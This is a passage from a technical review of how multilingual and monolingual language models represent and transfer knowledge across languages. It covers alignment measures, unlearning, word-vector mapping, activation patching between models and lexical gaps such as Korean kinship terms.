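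With the 419-language tokenizer, this ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With two-language tokenizers, French rose to 0.56 and Arabic to 0.33. The ratio rose less for German and hardly at all for Chinese. Better tokenization therefore made models store more of their facts in the same neurons for both languages. But the models could have read a fact in both languages, so this does not show that they learned it in one and used it in the other.

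#### Othello in several languages

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, found a clearer separation between alignment and transfer in an artificial setting. They trained small decoders to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Each "language" had its own tokens for the moves, so sequences in different languages could describe the same game.

A probe trained to reconstruct the board from hidden states in one language was applied to another to measure alignment. With no shared tokens, it got 53% of the squares right. In the simplest languages, with one token per move, one shared token raised this to 82% and two raised it to 97%. The states were also close to interchangeable, since editing the board with a probe from the other language changed the predicted moves almost as accurately as editing it with a probe from the same language.

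A further experiment tested whether new learning in one language would transfer to the other. The models were first trained only on games that began with the same three moves. Further training in one language on games with other openings made them better at predicting moves in that language but worse in the other, even with eight shared tokens and well-aligned states.

Transfer appeared when the models read either language but always predicted the next move in a common set of output tokens. In that setup, for two languages with one token per move, the language left out of further training improved as much as the one included. Part of what a model learns in further training is probably how to turn a board into moves in one particular language. If the new skill is in layers that produce only that language's tokens, a shared board representation does not help the other language. Training on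 one language can also worsen performance in the other, so the decline does not prove that no knowledge transferred.

Othello has only 64 squares and a well-defined state behind every sequence, while natural languages have no obvious common set of output tokens. But the experiment shows that shared representations are not enough for new learning in one language to transfer to another.

#### Alignment and the direction of training

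Veitsman, Liu and Schütze report a similar problem with natural languages in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They further trained the encoder XLM-R to bring the vectors of translations closer together, then trained it on tasks in English and tested it in nine other languages.

When the whole encoder was trained on the task, the extra alignment changed average accuracy by between −4 and +4 percentage points. When the encoder was frozen and only a classifier was trained on top, the effects were larger and depended on the kind of alignment. In sorting sentences by topic, aligning whole sentences raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points from a baseline of 72%, while aligning only tokens lowered it by 6 to 20 points.

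Their explanation is that the alignment and task objectives often push the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so a step that improves one does nothing for the other, to a first approximation. Alignment can help when the encoder is frozen, but this benefit mostly disappears once task training updates the encoder. Their alignment training raised the cosine similarity between translated sentences by less than 0.02 in most cases, so a stronger intervention might have had a larger effect.

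### Evidence that alignment does help

Other studies find that transfer is correlated with alignment. Models tend to be more accurate on tasks in languages with higher MEXA scores. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on a task in five languages and tested them in 25 more. Transfer correlated strongly with how well the languages were aligned in the model before fine-tuning. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested models on questions in one language after showing them examples of the task in another language in the prompt. Alignment between the two languages predicted success much better than their linguistic similarity did.

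Such correlations may have a common cause. A model trained on a lot of Spanish text will probably represent Spanish sentences well and answer Spanish questions well, whether or not the good representations improve the answers.

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, avoided part of this problem by comparing questions within the same language. They took questions that a model answered correctly in English and checked whether it also answered the translations correctly. When it failed, its middle layers tended to represent the translated question and its answer options less like the English version than when it answered correctly.

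They then copied the hidden state from Llama 3.1 8B's successful English run into its failing run in another language, which often corrected the answer. States from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter worked less well, so the copied state carried more than the letter. This is good evidence that the model can use English states when it answers in another language. It is weaker evidence that misalignment caused the error, because the copied state could contain the answer that the English run had already worked out. The tests also measured reading comprehension and common sense rather than knowledge learned in one language.

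Training a model to align languages tests causation more directly. *AlignX* (2025) reports that this improves knowledge transfer, and that more alignment data further improves non-English translation. But the alignment data consists of translated sentences, which could also teach a model vocabulary and translation. Gaber and colleagues added an alignment objective during initial training and got a transfer score of only 2.5%. They excluded the invented facts from the aligned text and matched passages roughly by their position in translated documents, so their alignment method may have been too crude to work.

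#### Larger models

The effect of scale is also disputed. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Gaber and colleagues, found that gaps in knowledge between languages narrow as models grow. The disagreement may partly come from what each study measures. Suppose a small model gains 20 points of accuracy from native exposures and 1 point from foreign ones, while a large model gains 60 and 3. The large model gains three times as much from foreign exposures, which is what matters to a user, but its transfer score is still 5%, so it has not become better at sharing knowledge between languages.

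Pretrained models may share much more knowledge across languages than these scores suggest. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B scored 97 on questions in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 12 in Chinese after further training in English. If the model learned the answers from that further training, most of them were available in German and some in Russian. Gemma was trained on far more text than the models of Gaber and colleagues, and its tokenizer lets English and German share many tokens. The result comes from a single run, but it is a reason not to assume that large commercial models would also score near zero.

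### Whether models answer alike in every language

Researchers can't control the training data of commercial models, but they can ask the models the same question in several languages. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) did this with GPT-3.5. They had the model translate or paraphrase the questions itself, so that it could not fail merely because it interpreted a translator's wording differently.

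The questions were about facts such as a company's headquarters or a writer's year of birth. Ohmer and colleagues measured consistency, the share of questions that got equivalent answers in both versions, whether or not the answers were right. Consistency can't reach 100% if accuracy differs between the versions. For example, if a model gets 80% right in English and 60% right in German, its answers to at least 20% of the questions must disagree, so consistency can't exceed 80%.

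GPT-3.5 stayed below this limit in every comparison, even when it was about equally accurate in both languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its answers to the English and German versions agreed only 51.2% of the time. Randomness does not explain most of the disagreement, because its answers were much more consistent when it was asked the identical question twice.

Some of the inconsistency between languages is sensitivity to wording of any kind, so these results do not show that the model stores knowledge by language. When Ohmer and colleagues paraphrased English questions about Olympic downhill medallists, consistency was 61.5%, compared with 88.9% when they repeated the same question. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and its successors may do better.

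*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) traces inconsistent answers across languages to a failure to match the names of people, places or things. Models rarely answer consistently when they fail to match these names, and prompts that help them do so make the answers more consistent. This fits the idea that recalling a fact learned in another language depends on connecting its subject's names in the two languages.

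#### Knowledge that is missing in English

Most studies test whether knowledge transfers from English to other languages. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, studied the reverse by translating factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English with Google Translate.

| Model | Chinese / English | Korean / English | Arabic / English |
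|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5 / 54.5 | 63.6 / 60.3 | 61.6 / 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.5 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 / 52.8 | 69.6 / 62.1 | 79.9 / 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 / 61.2 | 78.1 / 67.6 | 83.8 / 77.5 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the models answered a higher percentage of questions correctly in the original language than in English, although they are generally strongest in English. The knowledge was evidently in the model but harder to reach through English. Part of the gap may come from the translation, which can make a local name or term unrecognisable.

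Telling a model to think in the original language and answer in English recovered a little of the loss. Gemini's accuracy on the English version of the Korean questions rose from 67.6% to 69.3%, still far below the 78.1% it reached in Korean.

#### Training for consistency

Several groups have tried to make answers more consistent across languages through further training. In *PolyFact*, Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that made multiple-choice answers most consistent did not carry over to questions that models answer in their own words. Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between languages carried over best, including to languages outside the training set. Models trained this way also had fewer language-specific components, which suggests some increase in sharing across languages.

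*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that improvements in consistency carried over weakly to other kinds of questions unless the answers had a similar format. The models may therefore mostly have learned to give matching answers across languages in one kind of test. Consistency is also not always desirable, according to the paper. For instance, a question about which emergency number to call may need different answers in Japanese and Portuguese.

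### Forgetting across languages

Unlearning methods try to remove particular facts from a trained model, for example to protect someone's privacy. If a model stores a fact once for all languages, removing it in English should remove it in every language. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that the effects of unlearning mostly stay within one language but spread somewhat between similar languages, such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* also found that the effects spread more between languages that share a script or family.

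This is weak evidence for separate storage. An unlearning method could stop the model from producing the English answer without removing the fact, and the model could then still give the answer in other languages even if it stored the fact only once. The choice of method makes a large difference. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), a method designed for multilingual unlearning had the best result in 58 of 84 comparisons on the languages used for unlearning and in 72 of 84 on other languages.

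In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck examined how models store facts, using facts about fictional authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. A model passes their statistical test of forgetting if the p-value is above 0.1. When they used a method called FLAT to remove facts from Llama 3 in English, the model narrowly failed the test in English (p = 0.084) and failed by a wide margin in Spanish (p ≈ 10⁻¹²). With their own method, UNLEARN, the model passed in both English (p = 0.257) and Spanish (p = 0.197).

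UNLEARN finds and removes the directions in a model's weights that encode a set of facts. Lizzo and Heck separated the directions shared by all the languages from those specific to one language. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the facts in every language, while its general performance stayed high. Removing the directions specific to one language caused forgetting almost only in that language. Recall in a language therefore depends on both the shared directions and that language's own.

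Script also affected the results. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 failed the test in Hindi, with 0.040, but passed it with 0.174 when the Hindi was in Latin letters. Forgetting also spread better in Llama 4 and Magistral than in the earlier models Llama 3 and Mixtral. The common directions, like the shared neurons that von Rad and colleagues found, show where a model keeps a fact after training, but not that it could have learned the fact from one language alone.

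## Models trained separately on one language each

When one network learns several languages, its shared weights, shared tokens and mixed training batches can all lead it to represent the languages similarly. Two networks that each learn one language have none of these. If an English model and a German model still arrange translations in the same way, the cause must be the texts (which may cover the same topics), the languages (which may have similar structure), the world that both describe, or the models' common design and training procedure.

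Each model starts from its own random numbers, so the models do not place words in the same coordinates. Their spaces may still be alignable, but researchers have to find a map between them before they can compare words. Finding such a map is evidence against the anchor explanation, but the alignment could come from shared meaning or shared structure.

### Linear maps between word vectors

Research on these maps predates transformers. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) used fixed word vectors, which a small network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. They plotted the vectors for number and animal words in English and Spanish, and after they rotated the plots by hand, the two arrangements looked much alike.

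They then took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, translated them with Google Translate, and looked for the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ |Wxᵢ − zᵢ|²,

where xᵢ is the vector of a word and zᵢ is the vector of its translation. Unlike a Procrustes rotation, W can also stretch the space. To translate a new word x, they computed Wx and took the nearest word in the other language. This table gives the share of correct translations for the next 1,000 words, compared with two simpler methods:

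| Direction | Similar spelling | Co-occurrence counts | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 13% | 19% | 33% |
| Spanish to English | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| English to Czech | 5% | 9% | 27% |
| Czech to English | 7% | 11% | 23% |

These figures are somewhat low because a synonym of the dictionary translation counts as an error. With several billion words of news text, accuracy from English to Spanish rose to 53%, or 75% if the right word only had to be among the five nearest. Names and numbers could not have served as anchors in the table's experiments, because the researchers had dropped words with capital letters and replaced all numbers with a single token.

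Mikolov and colleagues attribute the match between languages to concepts "grounded in the real world", such as a cat being smaller than a dog, but their experiment does not test this explanation. Word vectors reflect which words occur together, and these patterns may match because the languages describe the same world or because newspapers everywhere cover similar events in similar ways.

The linear map is also only an approximation. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate maps to different neighbourhoods of the word space, such as the one around "multivitamins". The further apart two neighbourhoods were, the more their best maps differed.

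### Finding the map without a dictionary

A dictionary of 5,000 words gives the method a lot of help. If two spaces really have the same shape, the shape alone should reveal which words correspond. Conneau and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea, which Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, describe and test:

1. Train word vectors for each language separately.
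2. Train a second network to distinguish mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones, and at the same time adjust the map W to make this harder.
3. Use W to find pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treat them as a dictionary, and fit a Procrustes rotation to them. Repeat this step with the improved map.
4. When translating, correct the similarity scores for hubs, the vectors that lie close to many others.

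This works very well for English and Spanish but fails completely for some other pairs. This table shows the percentage of words translated correctly. In the last column, Søgaard and colleagues replaced step 2 with a rough dictionary of words that are spelled the same in both languages.

| Language pair | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
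| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 |

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that word-vector spaces do not in general have approximately the same shape across languages. But the last column shows that a fairly useful map from English to Finnish exists, so the method fails partly because it does not find that map. In about one run in ten, it did about as well for Estonian, Finnish and Greek as for Turkish. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, also attribute the failure to the starting point. They argue that step 3 works only if the first map is already good enough, and that for pairs such as English and Japanese it is not.

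Two other failures are harder to attribute to the search, because they involve English and Spanish, for which it normally succeeds. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the English and Spanish texts came from different types of source, such as Wikipedia for one and parliamentary debates or medical documents for the other. It also fell to zero when the researchers trained the two sets of vectors with different algorithms. The languages and the world they describe were the same in all these experiments, so a close match also requires similar topics and similar training. Søgaard and colleagues call Wikipedia "a near-parallel corpus", which may explain why it gives such good results.

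### Language differences or poor training

Søgaard and colleagues suspected that differences in word forms cause the failures. Finnish and Estonian, for example, have more than ten grammatical cases. Two years later, in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, the same three researchers gave more weight to training. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) point out that languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so their vectors may simply be bad.

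A control experiment mapped English to English, which should work perfectly with any amount of text if only differences between languages mattered. Instead, one side needed a million sentences before every frequent word matched itself, and five million before rarer words did. Most small Wikipedias have less text than that.

They then compared how well Spanish and Basque each map to English, using a dictionary to fit the maps. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct translation among the candidates.

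| Text used for Spanish and Basque | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Same amount of text, same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Also with word endings removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues attribute most of the variation between language pairs to training conditions. The Basque figures support this only in part. Matching the amount and topics of the text closed about a sixth of the gap. Removing word endings closed more, but mainly by lowering the Spanish score, and word endings are themselves a difference between languages. The comparison with Quechua shows more clearly that the amount of data matters. When Spanish had as little text as Quechua, its score fell from 0.572 to 0.037, about as low as Quechua's.

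The 2018 study had already tried to rule out a lack of data by training Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words, and accuracy was still zero. But that test used no dictionary, and the 2020 study always did. More data may therefore improve the best available map without making it easy to find from the shape of the vector spaces alone.

### An English network with new embeddings

Another way to avoid joint training is to reuse the layers of a monolingual model. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a BERT-style encoder on English, froze its layers, and trained new token embeddings on text in a second language. They then trained the layers on an English task with the English embeddings, swapped in the new embeddings, and tested the model in the second language.

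On XNLI, the basic version averaged 67.8% over 15 languages, compared with 71.1% for encoders trained jointly on English and one other language. Separate position embeddings and some added noise during task training raised it to 70.0%. Results were similar on XQuAD, a question-answering test created because XNLI might be solvable by matching words. The best version, which also had small trainable layers for the second language, scored 66.8, and the joint encoders scored 67.0. An encoder trained on top of two finished sets of word vectors that had been mapped onto each other scored only 39.5.

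Joint training is therefore not necessary for good transfer. The result is weaker evidence that models trained independently on different languages develop the same geometry, because the new embeddings had to adapt to layers already trained on English. The two languages also shared the mask and other special tokens, which can act as anchors.

Artetxe and colleagues also did the reverse, giving English embeddings to networks trained on other languages. These networks were about as good as a network trained on English at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but clearly worse at subject–verb agreement. Knowledge of word meaning seems to transfer between languages more easily than knowledge of grammar.

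Surprisingly, the method works poorly on a network that is already multilingual. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) retrained only XLM-R's embeddings, starting from random values, and got worse results than the unmodified model in every experiment. The suggested reason is that XLM-R keeps different scripts in different regions of its embedding space, and embeddings that all start from the same random distribution don't move into the regions its layers were trained to use.

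### Rotating one model's states onto another's

Wu and colleagues separately trained five monolingual encoders (English, French, German, Russian and Chinese) and fitted a Procrustes rotation between their hidden states, using 10,000 pairs of translated sentences. To test the rotated states, they trained extra layers to parse sentences or find names from the English encoder's states, then gave these layers rotated states from another language's encoder. This worked fairly well, better for parsing than for finding names, though usually less well than a bilingual encoder.

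The representations of the separately trained encoders had only slightly lower CKA similarity than those of the two languages within a bilingual encoder. The difference was smallest for distant languages, so joint training did not make their representations much more similar in shape.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) extended this work to decoders in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used the Goldfish models, which have 125 million parameters and 12 layers, each trained on about a gigabyte of text in one language. Across the 36 pairs among nine languages, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. Five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, built by different groups for different languages, averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

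CKA does not supply a map, so Zhou and colleagues fitted three kinds on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 others:

| Map | Translations retrieved | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Any linear map plus a shift | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The more flexible maps come closer to the target vectors on average but retrieve fewer translations. This is probably because they shrink or stretch some directions, which lowers the squared error but, unlike a rotation, changes the angles that retrieval depends on.

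The match is still far from exact. In the middle layers, where retrieval is best, the error that remains after rotation is 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the target vectors for the study's four pairs. About nine tenths of this error lies outside the ten directions in which the target vectors vary most. Retrieval can still succeed because sentences differ mainly along those ten directions, where the rotation works well.

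#### Data size and distance between languages

CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 megabytes to a gigabyte per language. This fits the hypothesis that better models become more alike, but also the simpler explanation that poorly trained models produce noisy vectors, as in the English-to-English control for word vectors.

Models of similar languages also match better. The CKA was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, its rank correlation with syntactic distance was −0.64. Family relationship and geographic distance had weaker correlations, but all these distances are correlated with each other, so the results don't establish syntax as the cause. An effect of syntax could mean that the world is not the only source of the common shape, since grammar should not matter if it were. But similar languages may also match better because translations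 between related languages are more literal and their speakers may write about more similar things.

English text in the other languages' training sets is unlikely to explain the results. In samples of 5,000 lines from each of the eight other languages in the main analysis, at most 0.1% of lines were English.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

To test whether a model can use rotated states from another model, Zhou and colleagues used activation patching between models. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and stored the hidden states at "France". They then ran the German model on the German version of "The capital of Japan is" and replaced its states at the word for Japan with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer to the last. They reused the rotations they had fitted on whole sentences. The 30 countries gave 30 × 29 = 870 combinations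 for each language.

A trial counts as a success if the patch raises the log-probability of the source prompt's answer, here "Paris". A patch without relevant content should raise it about as often as it lowers it, so the success rate expected by chance is about 50%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states had a success rate near 50%.

Rotated English states succeeded in 66 to 85% of trials, depending on whether the second model's language was French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. Patching a state from the same model, which needs no rotation, succeeded in 76 to 98%. For German, the researchers also tested other kinds of facts:

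| Fact asked for | Same-model state | Rotated English state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Author of a work | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |

The rotated states outperformed the random vectors in every comparison, including those for composers and inventors, which had only 56 trials each. However, 50% is not always the right baseline. For continents, a random vector lowered the probability of the source answer in almost every trial, perhaps because it disrupts the question and makes all continents less likely.

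The success measure is lenient because it counts a rise in probability from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand as a success, even if "Tokyo" remains the German model's top prediction. The results therefore do not support the paper's statement that patching usually "flips" the prediction. The success rates of 66 to 85% also come from the starting layer that worked best for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the rate for German was 79.7% instead of 85%.

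A more serious problem is that a patch could raise the probability of capitals in general. Zhou and colleagues noticed this with their unrestricted linear map, which often raised the original answer more than the new one, so they left it out of the main results. The success measure does not rule out the same effect for the rotation. A good test would be to patch in the state for a third country, such as Brazil, and check whether the probability of "Paris" still rises.

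The rotation is important, since unrotated English states did worse than chance. An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, had instead reported that states copied between Goldfish models without any rotation steered predictions in sensible directions. The later result is easier to believe, because nothing in separate training gives two models the same orientation.

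### Doing without translated pairs

Finding the rotation depends on thousands of translated sentences that show which points correspond. The rotation also matches new sentences, so the translations do not create the common shape, but it remains unclear whether the shape alone would be enough to match two languages. Two languages can also be alignable even when a model cannot use facts across them, as happened with the two clones of English that Gaber and colleagues trained in one network.

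*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) shows that modern text encoders can have enough structure in common to find a map between them without any paired examples. Its method, vec2vec, learns to map the sentence vectors of two encoders into a common space. For one pair of encoders, the vector it produced was closest to the right target 99% of the time, and for another pair 95%. Two baseline methods scored 0%. However, vec2vec translates between encoders rather than languages, and the failures of the earlier dictionary methods suggest that matching English to Finnish this way could be much harder.

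These results do not show how much of the common shape comes from similar topics. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on separate texts but did not vary the topics of those texts. An English and a German model could match partly because English and German writers cover the same football matches and film stars. Repeating the experiment with, say, English legal texts and German cookbooks would help show how much topic matters, as the mismatched word-vector experiments did.

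The close match between Goldfish models' middle layers may also depend partly on their identical design. Rotation works best in the middle layers within the Goldfish family, but when Zhou and colleagues compared an English Goldfish model with an English model from another family, CKA was lowest there. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) rotated five language models, one of which is not a transformer, into one space. Retrieval between models reached 91–93% at the final layer, but this result did not carry over to the middle layers. Models can therefore have similar final states without all being transformers.

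### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge towards a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. Monolingual models are a natural test case because their training texts describe the same world in different languages.

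The original evidence came from comparing language models with vision models on 1,024 images and captions. For each image, the measure finds the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score was 13.5% on 1,024 images, but only 0.8% when they searched for neighbours among 15 million.

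Koepke and colleagues explain the fall using the example of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model picks a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. They conclude that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently. Stronger language models had also tended to match vision models better, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

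Retrieval between languages also gets harder with more candidates. When Zhou and colleagues searched among all 5,000 of their sentences instead of only the 1,000 test sentences, the rotation's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 77.5%. Accuracy may not fall as far as the image scores did, because a good translation preserves nearly everything in the original, while a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows.

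Critics also disagree about what converges. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This is a weaker claim, since models that agree on distances must also agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly argues that structure converges but geometry does not. Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbour results show agreement on fine detail, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand mostly reflect broad categories.

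More recent evidence from comparisons between language models is favourable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 23 models from five families. It represented each word by the direction in a layer's hidden state that most affects that word's score in the output. For models from different families, the average CKA over 1,456 words rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. Within a family, similarity grew with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

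*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises the more basic objection that we cannot judge whether representations converge without first stating which differences between them are allowed to remain. Even unrelated vectors can match on a small sample if any linear map is allowed, while models of different sizes will generally fail a test that requires all distances to agree. The experiments on monolingual decoders meet this objection better than most, because they allow only a rotation and test it on new sentences. They show that the main directions of the spaces correspond, but the remaining error is too large for the models to have learned identical representations.

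## Differences in word meaning that remain between languages

The patching and dictionary experiments mostly used frequent words or simple nouns with an accepted one-word translation, so they provide little evidence about words that have no exact counterpart in another language.

Other parts of the vocabulary are harder to match because languages divide them differently. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) lists kinship, colours, food, body parts, and verbs for cutting and breaking among the fields in which linguists have studied such differences. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Some words for emotions, such as the German "Schadenfreude", and for institutions, such as "sabbath", have no one-word equivalent in many languages.

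### A word that splits in translation

Korean has no everyday word with exactly the same meaning as "brother". A man's older brother is his *hyeong*, a woman's older brother is her *oppa*, and a younger brother of either is a *namdongsaeng*. A toy model could represent these words with two coordinates. The first is 1 for an older brother and −1 for a younger one. The second is 1 for a man's brother, −1 for a woman's brother, and 0 if the word can mean either. *Hyeong* is then at (1, 1), *oppa* at (1, −1) and *namdongsaeng* at (−1, 0).

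If the vector of "brother" is the average of its uses, its position depends on which brothers people write about:

| Uses of "brother" in the English text | Vector | Distance to *hyeong* and *oppa* | Distance to *namdongsaeng* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third for each Korean word | (0.33, 0) | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Half about younger brothers | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The nearest Korean word differs between the two rows, although "brother" means the same in both. If the model put all four words at a single point, it would lose both coordinates and, with them, the distinction between an older brother and a younger one.

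Hidden states can partly avoid this problem because they depend on context. In "her older brother called", attention can move the state for "brother" towards *oppa*, but "my brother called" doesn't contain enough information to determine the right word, so a translator has to find out more or guess. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) cites evidence that translation systems distort sentences with such kinship terms more than other sentences.

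Korean has several words for "brother", so English and Korean words can't all be matched one to one, but the two languages could still share a space. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) describes a language-neutral hierarchy of sibling concepts and marks the ones for which a language has no word. In a space organized this way, "brother" would be a region containing the Korean words.

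Multiple-choice tests can hide a model's difficulty with words whose meanings differ between languages. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested kinship terms in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term from four options in 90.67% of cases, but produced an acceptable term in only 36% of the same cases without options. Because the options display the answer and the model does not have to write it in another script, the gap does not prove that the model knows the words but fails to retrieve them. Retrieval tests on vectors may be similarly easy, because they also involve choosing among given candidates.

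### Emotion words without an equivalent

Jung and colleagues tested whether a model's geometry reveals which words lack an equivalent. They used models trained only on Korean and English and put emotion adjectives into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean counterpart. They measured each word's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the other language, correcting for hubs. They expected this similarity to be lower for "gap words", which have no one-word translation.

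The comparison was repeated in 4,000 spaces per language, which differed in model, layer, vector processing and the random choice of training words. Gap words tended to have lower similarity in 94% of the spaces for Korean words and 97% for English words. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the spaces come from only five models and reuse the same 19 Korean and 27 English gap words.

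Given one gap word and one other word, a classifier based on the similarities would rank the gap word as more likely to be a gap 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. It identified 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also wrongly flagged a fair number of other words. So the vectors contain information about missing equivalents, at least for emotion words in this pair of languages.

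However, the classifier uses only similarity scores, so it could also flag a word because it is rare. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, found that abstract nouns matched their translations more often than physical nouns in four families of models. In Llama-2 13B, for example, the rates between French and English were 63% for abstract nouns and 50% for physical nouns. Peng and Søgaard attribute the difference to frequency, because the abstract nouns occur on average 3.6 times as often in the English Wikipedia.

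Shared tokens can hide a difference in meaning between languages. In the Dutch–English models of *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, a word with one vocabulary entry for both languages had similar vectors in both, whether or not its meanings matched. The models still represented the contexts preceding the word as dissimilar.

### Which meanings match best

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using fixed word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They took each word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and translated them into another. They then correlated the word's similarities to its neighbours in the first language with the corresponding similarities in the second, repeated this in the other direction, and averaged the two results.

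Concrete words did not match better than abstract ones. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. Numbers, words for time and common kinship terms such as "daughter" and "aunt" matched best, scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. English words averaged 0.53 when Thompson and colleagues compared two sets of vectors trained on different English texts, so much of the mismatch between languages also occurs within a single language.

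The high scores for kinship terms are consistent with the Korean example. Thompson and colleagues attribute the scores to the regular structure of kinship vocabulary, in which a few properties, such as sex and generation, distinguish most words. "Brother" can be close to "sister" and "father" in every language even if only some languages also distinguish siblings by relative age.

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less between languages. They compared the distances between all pairs of 10,000 words, not just near neighbours. Languages grouped words into similar clusters, such as foods or body parts, but differed more in how those clusters relate to each other. This suggests that a test limited to near neighbours can miss much of the variation between languages.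 It also means that concrete nouns are not easy to align across languages on every measure.

Thompson and colleagues also compared their vectors with data on colexification, the use of one word for several meanings, as when Hungarian "hét" means both "seven" and "week". By this measure, languages are similar if their words combine the same meanings. The two measures were positively correlated, but the vectors explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in people's ratings of Dutch–English translations. Two languages can combine the same meanings in a word but differ in how often they use each meaning, which affects the vectors but not the colexification data.

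Languages of more similar cultures had better-matched word vectors, even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and language history. Colexification was not significantly related to cultural similarity. Vectors therefore seem to capture cultural differences in how people use words, but those differences can include what people write about.

### How a second language changes English concepts

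*Double Trouble* examines whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. The researchers trained 40 decoders, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers, using the same design, tokenizer and training procedure. Each bilingual model was trained on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German, with about 49 million tokens per language.

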